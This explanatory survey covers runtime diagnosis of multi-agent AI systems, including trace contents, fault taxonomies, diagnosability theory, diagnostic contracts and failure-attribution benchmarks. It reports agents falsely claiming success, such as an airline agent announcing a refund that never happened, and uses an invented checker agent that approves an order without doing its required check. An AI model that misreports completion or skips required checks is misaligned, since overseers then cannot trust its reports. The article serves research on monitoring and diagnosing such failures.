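# Runtime diagnosis of AI agents: reading the state of a running system for faults and behaviour

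## How an AI agent runs and what it means to diagnose it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as calling a tool or sending a message, and receives their results until a task ends. Many agent systems split the work among components with separate roles, such as a planner, a searcher and a checker. A run is one execution of the system, from the start of the task to its end, and a step is one action by one component. Runtime diagnosis tries to determine, from the records and state of a run, whether something has gone wrong, where, and why.

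Agents still need runtime diagnosis even when their components have been tested beforehand. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on agent validation and argue that failures often arise from how the planner, memory, tools and users work together. If so, evidence about each part alone cannot support a claim about the whole system. Their study classifies the literature and does not measure how often such failures occur, but their argument explains why diagnosis starts from the complete run.

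### The agent loop

A run begins when a person or another program supplies a task. The harness, which is the program surrounding the language model, assembles a text containing the task, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the run so far. The model receives this text and produces an output. If the output is a tool call, the harness executes the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The cycle continues until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time or steps. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness).

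Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, write the loop in the standard notation of sequential decision-making:

a_t = π(o_t, m_t)

m_{t+1} = μ(m_t, o_t, a_t)

s_{t+1} ~ T(· | s_t, a_t)

The index t counts turns of the loop. At each turn, the agent receives an observation o_t, such as a tool's response, and has a memory m_t, which consists of the text in the model's input and any external store. The policy π, in practice the language model, maps both to an action a_t. The function μ then updates the memory; it may append the new material, summarise it or drop some of it. The action may also change s_t, the state of the world outside the agent. T gives the probability of each possible next state, and ~ means that the next state is drawn at random from those probabilities.

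The action depends on o_t and m_t, never directly on s_t. If an observation misrepresents the world, the model can reason correctly and still act wrongly. Chance enters through T and at other points in the run. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attaches to every operation a term ξ for the random and external factors that affect its outcome, including sampling of the model's output and responses from external services. A second run of the same task can therefore go differently.

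### A purchase that goes wrong

Suppose a company asks an agent to order 100 keyboards at the supplier's current price. This invented system has four components: a planner, a searcher, a buyer and a checker. The supplier's page lists the keyboard at €34, but the searcher's price tool holds an old copy of the price list that shows €28.

| Step | Component | Action | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
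| 1 | Planner | Sets out the work: find the price, write the order, check it, place it | A plan |
| 2 | Searcher | Fetches the outdated price | A successful tool call that returned €28 |
| 3 | Buyer | Writes €28 into a draft order | A saved draft |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the draft without opening the supplier's page, although its instructions require the comparison | "Approved" |
| 5 | Buyer | Places the order | A confirmation number |

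No step raises a software error. The price tool responds in the right format, the draft is valid, and the order system accepts it. Nobody notices the mistake until an invoice arrives at €34 apiece.

### Four things called state

Writers on agents use the word "state" for at least four different things, and knowledge of one may leave the others open.

In the formulas, s_t is the state of the outside world, such as the supplier's page, the order system, a mailbox or a bank account. Wu and colleagues examined how 12 agent systems save their work and restore it after an interruption. They treat the outside world separately because it does not roll back with the agent. For example, returning the purchasing agent to step 4 does not withdraw the order from step 5.

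The running process, the program in the computer's memory while the agent works, also has its own state. This includes open connections, background programs and the positions of random-number streams. A generator produces a fixed sequence from a given starting value, so an exact restoration needs both that value and the number of draws already made. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) credits Pakhomov and Nijkamp with showing that restored runs can lack this position. Comparing several copies of one snapshot does not reveal that the position is missing, because a check inside a snapshot cannot detect what the snapshot left out, as *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software-engineering agents, reduces the problem by banning background processes, so that everything that persists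 between turns is on disk.

The history shown to the model is the text that the harness sends with a call, which may differ from the stored conversation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on AgentOps* that many frameworks keep only a sliding window of recent text and can lose the instructions given at the start. The history can also stop matching the files it describes. Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malware from a repository, scans the result and records a pass. If a rollback then restores the old files but keeps the history, the model receives an accurate record of the clean scan, but the files contain the malware again.

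Structural state is how a run is organised at a given moment: where it is in the plan, which components have acted, what depends on what, and which versions of memory and shared data are in use. After step 3 of the purchase, the draft depends on the price from step 2, the checker has not acted yet, and an old version of the price list is in use. No single message necessarily contains all of this information.

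The literature has no agreed definition of structural state, so the one just given is a working definition. Related terms also vary in meaning. Feng and colleagues use "system state" for task progress, shared results, the availability of agents and records of failures, as opposed to the local state of one agent. *Towards Structured, State-Aware, and Execution-Grounded Reasoning for Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses "system state" for the state of the software under repair, "agent state" for the agent's explicit understanding of that software, and "structure" for how the parts of that understanding fit together. In *AgentSoV* (2026), the "diagnostic state" is a hidden vector that depends on the previous stage's vector, the current input, any disturbance and noise, and is partly visible in measurements of each stage's output. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*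 (2026) applies "structural" to defects in the connections between stages, such as documents that disappeared between ingestion and processing on every run. Results about "state" or "structure" from one of these works therefore can't be applied to another without checking what each one measured.

### What a trace contains and omits

A trace is the system's record of a run. Tracing software commonly arranges it as nested records called spans. The outermost span covers the whole run and contains a span for each component's turn, which contains a span for each model call or tool call. Each span includes its start and end times, a pointer to the span that encloses it and, if developers have enabled this, the inputs and outputs. A handover, in which one component passes work to another, has its own record or appears as a link between two spans. Standards such as OpenTelemetry define the format.

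Wang and colleagues regard the inputs and outputs of each call as the essential part of the record. A model generates what is sent between the parts of an agent, whereas users or fixed rules determine what programs send each other in an ordinary web service. A list of an agent's calls without their contents therefore leaves out most of what could have gone wrong. They would also record checkpoints of memory and environment at each step and, for models that a company runs itself, internal data such as the probabilities of candidate words. Their comparison of 17 monitoring tools covers only metrics, logs and traces.

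The trace of the purchase contains the figure €28 but not €34, because no component requested the supplier's page. It also has no entry for the comparison that the checker skipped, because tracing software records only what happens. A diagnoser, meaning the person, program or model that reads the trace and states what went wrong, has to infer the omission from the checker's instructions and the lack of a page request in the checker's span. If the trace stores only the word "approved", it doesn't show why the checker skipped the comparison. The instruction may have dropped out of the text that the model received, or the model may have received it and approved anyway.

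Saved files do not always fill such gaps. In *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents trade in a simulated marketplace, a database checkpoint captures the marketplace, but logs and workspace files are not enough to restore the harness exactly. Running the agent again does not reliably fill the gaps either. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes two practices called "replay". One gives recorded inputs to a live model, whose outputs may differ from the original, and the other reconstructs the old run from stored responses. Even a faithful reconstruction may add nothing that the recording missed.

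### Fault, error and failure

The terms for what goes wrong in a system predate language models. Engineers of reliable systems commonly use the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2004. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it is dormant until it produces one.

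In the purchase, the old copy of the price list is a fault. It lies dormant until step 2, when it puts €28 into the agent's memory. That wrong value is an error, and step 3 spreads it to the draft. The failure comes at step 5, when the order leaves the system at the wrong price. Until then the error is latent in the taxonomy's sense, because no message or signal indicates it. The same chain also runs between components. The price tool fails by delivering an old price, and that failure is an external fault for the searcher.

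The checker's lapse is also a fault. The checker is what Avižienis and colleagues call protective redundancy, a part that designers add to keep an error from becoming a failure. If it had opened the supplier's page, it could have caught the wrong price in the draft. The lapse may not recur on another run, which would make it an elusive fault, the taxonomy's term for a fault that nobody can reproduce systematically.

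The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter because every fault has causes of its own. One could go on to ask why the tool kept an old copy, and who configured it. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell describe "fault" as a concept that stops this regress at a point that depends on the viewpoint. The maintainer of the price tool would stop at the old copy, the developer of the agent might stop at the checker, and neither would be misreading the trace.

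### Failed runs without error messages

In the taxonomy, the keyboard order is an unsignalled failure. The purchasing agent delivers a lot of output, all of it plausible. Papers on agents tend to call this a "silent failure", but Avižienis and colleagues reserve that term for a system that delivers no output.

Such cases are common in the systems researchers have measured. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, classes 75.17% of the failures it observed as silent semantic errors and 24.84% as explicit ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of success with the databases they were supposed to change. In one case, an airline agent announced an updated reservation and a $686 refund, but the database had no record of either. On AppWorld, a suite of tasks in personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among designs that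 give an explicit completion signal. The 75.17% and 75.8% figures count different things in different systems, and neither is an estimate for agents in general.

The tools themselves often contribute, as the price tool does at step 2. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes database queries that run without errors but group by the wrong key or omit a required filter. The trace of such a run accurately records how the query executed but doesn't show that it computed the wrong thing. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) finds that having a second model review the answers is not enough in these cases. A language-model judge left about 70% of answers wrong when it had no test result showing that the tool's response could not be right. For the keyboards, such a test would be checking the supplier's page.

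*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is an independent researcher's account of a personal-assistant system in continuous use. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the system's silent failures, while 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks kept passing during most incidents. These figures come from one system and one observer.

An error message does not prove that a run failed. A sample log in Wang and colleagues' survey shows a weather tool timing out and the agent falling back on cached data, which may be adequate for the user's purpose. The same fallback would cause an error if the agent were looking up keyboards whose price had just risen, because the cached price would be out of date.

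### From detection to recovery

Diagnosis comprises several tasks that the literature often treats as one. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, here that the invoice does not match the order. Localisation means finding where the fault appears in the run, here in the draft's price and the tool response it came from. Attribution means identifying the component and step responsible. This takes further judgement, because the searcher at step 2 and the checker at step 4 are both candidates and researchers define the decisive step in different ways. Explanation means describing the mechanism, here that the price came from an old list and the checker approved the draft without a comparison. Recovery means correcting the consequences, which here requires cancelling an order with the supplier, since restoring the agent's memory would leave that order in place.

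Published schemes divide these tasks differently. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* separates error detection from fault diagnosis, which identifies the location and type of an error's cause. Wang and colleagues divide the work into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis and resolution. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) plants faults in five agent systems and gives a diagnosis method a trace without the markers of the planted fault. The method has to classify the fault and locate the affected span or component. It could do this well without explaining why the fault led to a failure, so a score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of performance on the others.

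A diagnosis made after a run can use the whole trace and often the outcome, while one made during a run has only the trace so far and usually no reference for how the rest should go. *ResonAct* (2026), which diagnoses multi-agent runs in progress, has a language model examine recent interactions, tool results and current measurements, and presents the result as an interpretation rather than a definitive root cause.

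Waiting until a run has ended to diagnose it also has drawbacks. *MAESTRO* reports that exceptions and timeouts are hard to attribute from records after the event, because the signals present during execution are missing by then. In the purchase, a monitor that intervened between steps 4 and 5 could open the supplier's page, read €34 and hold the order. An investigator a month later has the complete trace and the invoice, but the supplier may have changed the page again.

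## What a run's records can establish in principle

A diagnosis can fail because the diagnoser reasons badly about the trace, or because the trace does not contain the answer. A better diagnoser can help only in the first case. Researchers worked out how to recognise the second case in electronic circuits and automated plants long before language models, and recent work on agents builds on their definitions.

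### Candidate diagnoses from conflicts

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) begins with a description of how a system behaves when its parts work normally, a finite list of those parts, and an observation. If the observation contradicts the assumption that every part is working normally, at least one part must be abnormal.

A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working normally, given the description and the observation. A diagnosis is a set of components whose abnormality, with all others normal, is consistent with both. It must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would do. A hitting set shares at least one component with every conflict set, and Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

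The keyboard order from the previous section gives a small example, if the searcher includes its price tool and the description consists of two rules:

- A normal searcher obtains the supplier's current price, and a normal buyer copies it into the draft.
- A normal checker approves only a draft that contains the supplier's current price.

The investigator observes that the supplier charges €34 and that the checker approved a draft at €28. The conflict sets are {searcher, buyer} and {checker}, so the diagnoses are {searcher, checker} and {buyer, checker}. The trace also shows that the price tool returned €28, so {searcher} is a conflict set by itself and {searcher, checker} is the only remaining diagnosis.

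All of this depends on the €34 figure, which the trace does not contain. Without it, nothing in the trace contradicts the two rules, and the only diagnosis is the empty set. Reiter considers this correct, since an observer who sees nothing wrong has no reason to suspect a component. But if an agent often fails silently, an empty diagnosis is weak evidence that a run was healthy.

More observations can also overturn a diagnosis. In one of Reiter's circuits, three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) feed two adders. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3. Each multiplier receives 3 and 2, so both adders should output 12, but A1 outputs 10. There are four diagnoses: {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. M2 cannot be the only faulty part, because its error would also have changed the output of A2. If an engineer then measures the output of M2 and finds 5, both adders should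 output 11, but neither does. The measurement rules out all four diagnoses, and four new ones with three components each replace them.

Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that Reiter's published algorithm for computing the hitting sets can miss diagnoses, and they corrected it. The characterisation of diagnoses as hitting sets does not depend on that algorithm.

Two requirements make the theory hard to apply to agents. Someone has to specify normal behaviour, which is easy for a multiplier but hard for a planner that could reasonably divide a task in many ways. The list of components that might fail must also be complete in advance. Reiter concedes that this second requirement prevents his theory from handling bridge faults, which are unintended connections between parts of a circuit.

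### Faults that no observation reveals

Diagnosability is a property of a system and its observer, and engineers can examine it before any run. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath et al., 1995) considers systems that change state through events, only some of which an observer can see. Faults are among the events the observer cannot see. The system is diagnosable if there is a fixed number n such that, n events after any fault, every run that looks the same to the observer also contains that fault.

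The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) give short examples in which the observer sees the signals p and r but not the error e, and healthy runs show p forever.

- If an error always leads to one more p and then r forever, the system is diagnosable, because r appears only after an error.
- If p continues forever after an error, the system is not diagnosable, because faulty and healthy runs look identical.

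In the purchase example, the invoice corresponds to r. Until it arrives, a run that used an outdated price of €28 has the same trace as a run in which €28 was correct.

Bollig writes diagnosability as G(φ → F K_a P φ), which means that whenever the fault φ occurs, the observer a will eventually know that it occurred, with no limit on the delay. In another of his examples, r always follows an error, but any number of p signals may come before r. That system satisfies Bollig's formula but not the condition of Sampath and colleagues, which requires a fixed limit on the delay. A monitor that has to stop an order before it goes out needs the fixed limit.

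A missing signal can also be informative. In a fourth system, the step with the error produces no visible signal. The observer can infer the error only because every healthy step produces a visible p and the observer counts the steps. Drawing the same inference from an agent's log requires knowing that the log would have recorded the event if it had happened.

Bollig's monitors give one of three verdicts on a property of a run: "true" if the property holds in every run compatible with the observations, "false" if it holds in none, and "?" otherwise. Computing these verdicts requires a model of the runs that the system can produce. No complete model of that kind is available for an agent whose language model writes free text. *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?* (2026) extends the question to aggregate traces and offers tests for finite samples, but no general theorem.

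### Diagnostic contracts

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, avoids modelling the whole system by examining one rule at a time. The rules govern how agents pass on, accept, store and act on shared information, and Han calls them collective mechanisms. A diagnostic contract specifies what counts as a violation of one such rule and which records can establish it. Han writes contracts for four mechanisms:

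| Mechanism | Violation | Record that can settle the question | Similar case that is not a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Required information never reaches the agent that needs it | The receiving agent's actual input | The missing information was irrelevant to the decision |
| Admission | The system accepts or weighs evidence against its rules | The admission decision and the origin of each report | The system correctly rejects a suspicious report |
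| State maintenance | The system loses or overwrites an accepted item, or lets it go stale | Shared state before and after the update | The change affects state that the task does not use |
| Action | The system does not carry out a correct decision as a valid action | The submitted action and its receipt | The decision itself was wrong |

Han's main example concerns admission. A team of agents must choose between two verdicts, BETA and DELTA. Two independent sources support BETA, each with a weight of two. Two reports support DELTA, each with a weight of three, but they reproduce the same wire story, and the admission rule counts duplicates of a single source only once. BETA should therefore win by four to three. In one run, the admission step counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by six to four.

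The system still answered BETA. The aggregator, the agent that combines the reports, had instructions that repeated the rule, and its recorded reasoning shows that it merged the copies itself. An investigator who looks only at failed runs would miss this one. The public transcript would not help either, because a run with a working admission step could have produced the same text, whereas the admission log distinguishes the two cases.

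Let Ω be the set of complete runs for a given task, each described in full, including events that no log recorded. The violation predicate p is 1 for a run that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. In the example, p(w) = 1 if the admission step of run w counted the copies as independent.

An investigator has only an evidence bundle, E = (R, P, C, S). R contains the records, such as the log entry showing that both copies were admitted. P contains their provenance, in this case that this run's admission step wrote the entry about these two reports. C contains the specifications, including the admission rule and the common origin of the copies. S specifies where the records are complete, for instance that the log lists every report considered in the decision.

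Two principles limit what one may infer from a bundle. The first is that a missing record does not prove that an event did not happen. In the purchase, the lack of a page request counts against the checker only if the trace is known to include all of the checker's requests. The second is that a record is authoritative only for the operation it belongs to, so a list of installed tools does not prove that a particular agent could call one of them during the run. Han also checks the bundle for records that contradict one another or come from the wrong source. If the bundle fails, the measurement is invalid and Han gives no verdict on the mechanism.

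Let W(E) be the set of complete runs that agree with everything in the bundle. The verdict is then:

- supported, if p(w) = 1 for every run w in W(E);
- ruled out, if p(w) = 0 for every run w in W(E);
- unknown, otherwise.

A complete admission log supports the finding of a violation if it shows both copies admitted as independent, and rules it out if it shows them merged. With the public transcript alone, the correct verdict is "unknown", and a diagnoser that gives any other verdict claims more than the records justify, even if its guess is right.

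### Why missing records cannot reverse a verdict

Suppose someone deletes some records from a bundle E, leaves the rest unchanged and drops any claim of completeness that the remaining records no longer cover. Call the result E′. Since a missing record never counts as evidence of absence, every run that agrees with E also agrees with E′. Deletion can therefore add candidate runs but never remove them, so W(E) ⊆ W(E′).

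If the verdict under E′ is "supported", every run in W(E′) breaks the rule. Every run in W(E) is also in W(E′), so the verdict under E must also have been "supported". The same reasoning applies to "ruled out". A deletion can therefore change either verdict to "unknown" but never to its opposite. The proof requires that at least one run agrees with E, which the integrity check is meant to ensure. Otherwise, "every run breaks the rule" and "no run breaks the rule" would both be trivially true.

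Han calls part of the bundle a witness if it is enough to give the verdict by itself. As a corollary, deleting anything outside a witness leaves the verdict unchanged. The two results give a pair of tests for any diagnoser. Deletions must never reverse its verdict, and deletions outside a witness must not change it at all. Han presents the results as a basis for such tests and does not claim them as new theory.

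This result differs from Reiter's circuit, where one measurement overturned all four diagnoses, because the two methods draw different kinds of conclusions. Reiter looks for the smallest sets of faults that fit the observations, and a new observation can show that a small set is no longer enough. Han draws a conclusion only when it holds in every run compatible with the records, and a new record can only remove runs from consideration, so the conclusion still holds. As a result, Han's method returns many "unknown" verdicts. The guarantee covers missing records but not false ones. If a log is marked as listing every report but omits some, the verdict can be wrong, and the integrity check can detect the error only if another record contradicts the log.

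Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, tested how much depends on particular records when judging whether an agent fulfilled a duty, such as cancelling an order after its approval was revoked. They also allow an undetermined verdict. Under their criteria, one valid cancellation shows that the agent fulfilled its duty, even if other parts of the log are missing. To show that it did not, the log has to cover every channel and the whole period in which a valid cancellation could have occurred.

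The team built 450 pairs of runs from three agent benchmarks, and annotators judged that 398 of the pairs contained one run that fulfilled the duty and one that violated it. Removing one kind of evidence made the two records identical in 328 of these pairs (82.4%), up from 4. Restoring it separated 321 of the 328. In one pair, both runs record the same repair to a server's encryption settings, but a later rollback undoes it in one of them. Without evidence of whether the repair was still in place at the deadline, any diagnoser that always gives the same answer to the same input must be wrong about one of the two runs. The researchers chose evidence that bore on the verdict, so the 82.4% indicates how much the verdicts depended on that evidence, not how often ordinary logs lack it.

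### Breaking one mechanism at a time

To test the contracts, Han needed runs in which it was certain whether a mechanism had failed. Han therefore froze each run just before the mechanism acted and continued it from there in three ways: unchanged, with the mechanism broken, and with the mechanism restored. If the system had instead been rerun from the start with a broken mechanism, the agents might have written different reports, and those could have changed the answer. Checks during the runs confirmed that the three continuations had the same beginning, but later calls to the model could still differ by chance.

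Each test team had three agents that held reports, an aggregator, and a submitter that turned the decision into an action. The tasks had exactly known answers. In one kind, the team chose among four verdicts, as in the BETA/DELTA case, and in the other it identified one of 24 candidates by colour, shape and mark. Han ran 72 tasks that had not been used during development on each of four agent frameworks, for a total of 288 cases with three continuations each. All the agents used a model from the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash line.

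The contracts supported a violation in all 288 broken continuations and in none of the 576 others. This says little about diagnostic skill, since the program that applied the contracts read records written by the same software that broke the mechanisms. The informative result is how often the answer was still correct:

| Broken mechanism | Correct answer despite the violation |
|---|---|
| Routing | 0 of 72 |
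| Admission | 43 of 72 |
| State maintenance | 0 of 72 |
| Action | 0 of 72 |

The zeros follow from the design, because breaking any of those three mechanisms left the system no way to reach the correct answer. When admission was broken, the aggregator could still detect and correct the problem, and in 59.7% of cases the violation was not visible in the outcome.

That share depends on how much the model is allowed to write. In 24 of the 29 admission cases that failed, the model reached its limit of 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) before it answered. With a limit of 65,536 tokens and the same starting points, 58 of the 72 cases ended correctly. The violations were unchanged, but the aggregator could write enough to compensate for more of them. In a separate set of tasks, in which agents allocated work under capacity limits, 28 of 137 violations still ended in an optimal allocation.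 Han treats these counts as proof that a correct outcome can hide a broken mechanism, but doesn't estimate how often this happens in deployed systems.

### What diagnosers concluded from the records

Han next asked a language model to name the broken mechanism in the same 288 cases. The prompt described the four mechanisms but did not define when the evidence was sufficient. With only the agents' public messages and the final action, the model identified 76 (26.4%). When it also had internal records, such as each agent's actual input and the versions of shared state, it identified 182 (63.2%). The public material revealed little except failed actions, whose rejection is visible. With the internal records, the model identified every routing fault but still missed most faults in admission and state maintenance.

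A further experiment held the evidence constant and varied the diagnoser. Han prepared 384 cases, half with a violation and half without, and made four versions of each: one with all the relevant records, one without some irrelevant records, and two without decisive ones. The generic prompt made no mistakes on the full versions. It identified all 192 violations and raised no alarm on the 192 healthy cases. Its errors appeared when records were missing:

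| Prompt | Valid answers | Claimed a verdict when the correct one was "unknown" | Reversed its verdict after a deletion | Kept its verdict after an irrelevant deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1,536 of 1,536 | 576 of 768 | 138 of 1,152 | 259 of 384 |
| With the contracts | 1,199 of 1,536 | 53 of 533 | 0 of 748 | 287 of 287 |
| With the contracts and five examples | 1,031 of 1,536 | 8 of 435 | 0 of 561 | 227 of 228 |

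A diagnoser can thus score perfectly on complete records and still report certainty in three quarters of the cases where the records do not justify it. A benchmark with only complete records would not reveal this weakness.

The apparent benefit of the contracts is less certain. Both prompts that included them had much lower output limits than the generic prompt, and many of their answers were unusable. The unusable answers were concentrated among cases where the correct verdict was "supported", so the usable ones are not a fair sample. Both prompts fell short of the minimum standard Han had registered before the experiment for interpreting these rates, so the comparison is formally inconclusive. Yu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they classified 720 runs as compliant, violating or undetermined. A generic prompt classified 64.2% of them correctly, and a prompt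 that stated the contract classified 80.6% correctly. Their system, which extracts relationships from the log and then applies fixed rules, reached 87.1%.

Han also applied the contracts to software written by other teams. The contracts fitted four mechanisms in three systems, MetaGPT, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Co-STORM, and again supported a violation in every broken continuation and in no other. Han had to read the source code manually for each fit, and rejected several candidates. One was an approval gate, which did not fit the admission contract because it authorises actions, whereas the contract is about accepting evidence.

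The language model's behaviour carried over less well to records from Co-STORM, a research system in which several agents hold a conversation. With the contract prompt, it still answered "unknown" in all 28 cases where the decisive record was missing. But after irrelevant records were deleted, it kept its verdict in only 13 of 28 cases, compared with 287 of 287 on Han's own tasks. The fixed program that applied the contracts kept its verdict in all 28, so the instability came from the language model. The 28 cases come from 10 tasks of a different kind, and two model-based reviews had found the fit between contract and system ambiguous. The results therefore show that success on the benchmark did not transfer, but they do not measure how large the gap is.

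Existing trace collections rarely contain the records needed to check the contracts. Of 156 multi-agent traces from the TraceElephant benchmark, none supported a finding of violation, 147 were inconclusive, and 9 ruled out one narrow kind of routing failure. Yu and colleagues had annotators examine 360 runs from three collections, including TraceElephant, and only 29 remained undetermined, while 43 contained violations and 288 did not. Their study looked for different kinds of violation. In 29 of the 43 violating runs, an agent had made an unsupported claim, which a reader can often see in the messages, whereas usually only an internal log shows whether a message reached an agent's input.

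### Explaining components and explaining the system

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that explanations of single components do not add up to an explanation of the system. They rely on argument and earlier literature and report no experiment of their own. Their reasoning has five premises:

1. Existing methods can explain individual components. Saliency maps show which pixels influenced an image model, attention weights show which words a language model weighted heavily, and logs list the actions taken.
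2. These explanations have no common measure, so an investigator cannot directly compare an error in visual attention with a poor choice of tool.
3. Errors spread over time. A perception error at step t may restrict the reasoning at t+2, affect the choice of tool at t+4 and cause a failure at t+7, and an explanation of one action does not account for the whole sequence.
4. In a system that serves many users at once, a failure produces thousands of component explanations from overlapping runs, and it may be unclear which of them belong to it.
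5. Agent systems have emergent failures, in which the behaviour of the system cannot be reduced to the sum of the component explanations.

They conclude that diagnosis needs new methods that work on the system as a whole.

The contract results support a modified form of the premise about errors spreading. In the BETA/DELTA run, a correct explanation of the admission step would lead an investigator to expect DELTA, but the system answered BETA because of what the aggregator did next. The same happened in 43 of 72 admission cases, so knowing that a component failed is not enough to establish what the system did. The removal experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that records of what passed between components are also often indispensable. When they removed evidence that an agent had received a message, 69 of 80 pairs with opposite verdicts became identical. Removing evidence that an action depended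 on a particular piece of information did the same to 65 of 79.

None of these experiments tests the premise about a common measure, because contracts use logs without combining them with saliency maps or attention weights. *From Features to Actions* (2026) comes closer by comparing trace-based assessments with methods that attribute a model's output to its inputs. The attribution methods gave stable rankings for single predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but did not reliably diagnose failures in agent runs. The trace-based assessments consistently located the breakdowns, and found inconsistent state tracking 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. This is evidence against using one family of methods alone, but it does not rule out using that family's results as part of a larger explanation.

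Zhu and colleagues object to using SHAP, a popular attribution method, on an agent's components. SHAP divides the credit for a result among n contributors by measuring how much each one adds to every combination of the others, which requires values for all 2^n combinations. They argue that most combinations of an agent's components are meaningless, since a planner cannot work without the perception it depends on. One could give such combinations a value of zero, but if the system works only when all n components are present, each then receives exactly 1/n of the credit. Equal scores are useless for finding a fault, so the objection holds for strict pipelines, although for a slightly different reason. It does not rule out studying components one by one. Han replaced a working mechanism with a broken one instead of removing it, and could measure the effect on the whole system.

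The fourth premise is right that overlapping runs make it difficult to match records to requests. Identifiers that link each record to its run would remove part of this difficulty, but Zhu and colleagues do not measure how much would remain.

The premise about emergent failures remains an assertion, and whether it is true depends on what the "sum" of the component explanations includes. If it leaves out the connections between components, the premise is true of almost any machine. Even Reiter's five-part circuit cannot be diagnosed without knowing which multiplier feeds which adder. If the connections are included, Reiter's method derives diagnoses of the whole circuit from descriptions of its parts. The BETA/DELTA run can also be fully explained on that reading, because the admission log shows that both copies went through and the aggregator's reasoning shows that it merged them. Establishing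 emergence in the stronger sense would require a failure that stays unexplained even given complete explanations of every component and a complete record of what passed between them, and Zhu and colleagues do not present one.

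## Failed runs labelled by people and runs with planted faults

To measure how well a diagnoser works, researchers need runs whose faults they already know. Han obtained them by breaking one mechanism at a time. Most research on attribution uses either failed runs labelled by experts or runs with planted faults. The labelled failures occurred naturally, but experts often disagree about where the fault is. To plant a fault, researchers corrupt one step of a successful run and keep the result if the run now fails. They then know exactly where the fault is, but it may not resemble the faults that agents produce on their own.

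### Two definitions of the decisive step

The decisive step is the step a diagnoser blames for a failure. Researchers define it in two main ways, which can give different steps for the same run.

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, takes the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, write this correction rule as a formula. Let Ω(τ) be 1 if the run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let R(τ, t, a′) be the run that results when a corrected action a′ replaces the action at step t and the system carries out all later steps again. For a failed run, the decisive step is

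t* = min { t : Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1 }

and the responsible component is the one that acted at t*. (The formula printed in the paper has the two values of Ω the wrong way round, but the paper's algorithm uses them as they stand here.)

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the paper that introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, choose the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Let τ≤t be the first t steps of the run, and let C(τ≤t) be the set of feasible ways to continue from there. The sign ⊕ joins a beginning to a continuation:

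t* = min { t : Ω(τ≤t ⊕ τ′) = 0 for every τ′ in C(τ≤t) }

Under this inevitability rule, if a later component has the job of catching a mistake, the run remains recoverable until that component fails to catch it. In their example, an agent invents a fact at step t, and a verifier that should detect such inventions misses it at step t+2, so the verifier's step is the decisive one.

In the keyboard purchase, the correction rule picks step 2. If the searcher had returned €34 instead of €28, the buyer would have copied the right price and the order would have been correct. Correcting the checker at step 4 would also have saved the order, but step 2 comes first. The inevitability rule picks step 4, because the checker could still have stopped the order until it approved the draft. A developer would therefore look for the fault in the price tool under the correction rule, but in the checker under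 the inevitability rule. A diagnoser that answers "step 2" is right on the benchmark that uses the correction rule and wrong on the one that uses the inevitability rule.

Neither rule settles every case. The correction rule's result depends on how much a correction may change. The planner made no mistake at step 1, but a plan that told the searcher to open the supplier's page would also have saved the order. With a helpful enough correction, step 1 could be decisive in almost any run. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a minimal correction that repairs the local error without revealing the solution.

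The formula for inevitability has the opposite weakness, because it requires every feasible continuation to fail. After step 4, the buyer might still have opened the supplier's page on its own initiative, so the formula, read literally, gives step 5. The answer is step 4 only if we also apply the provision about roles, since checking prices is not the buyer's job. Nobody can examine every continuation in practice either, so *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that the researchers did not see the agent recover from the error.

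### Three procedures for questioning a model

Researchers commonly use one of three procedures to get an attribution from a language model. The procedures differ in how much of the trace the model receives at a time.

In the all-at-once procedure, a program gives a model the task and the complete trace in a single call and asks it to identify the responsible component and the decisive step. The model can compare early steps with late ones, but it has to find one step in a trace that may be very long.

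In the step-by-step procedure, the program shows the model step 1 and asks whether the failure originated there. If the answer is no, the program adds step 2 and asks again, continuing until the first yes. The model therefore judges each step without knowing what came afterwards. In the purchase, step 2 appears as a successful tool call that returned €28, which gives no reason for suspicion. A single false alarm also ends the search. If the model wrongly flags 5% of healthy steps and the decisive step is the twentieth, the model has only a 38% chance of reaching it.

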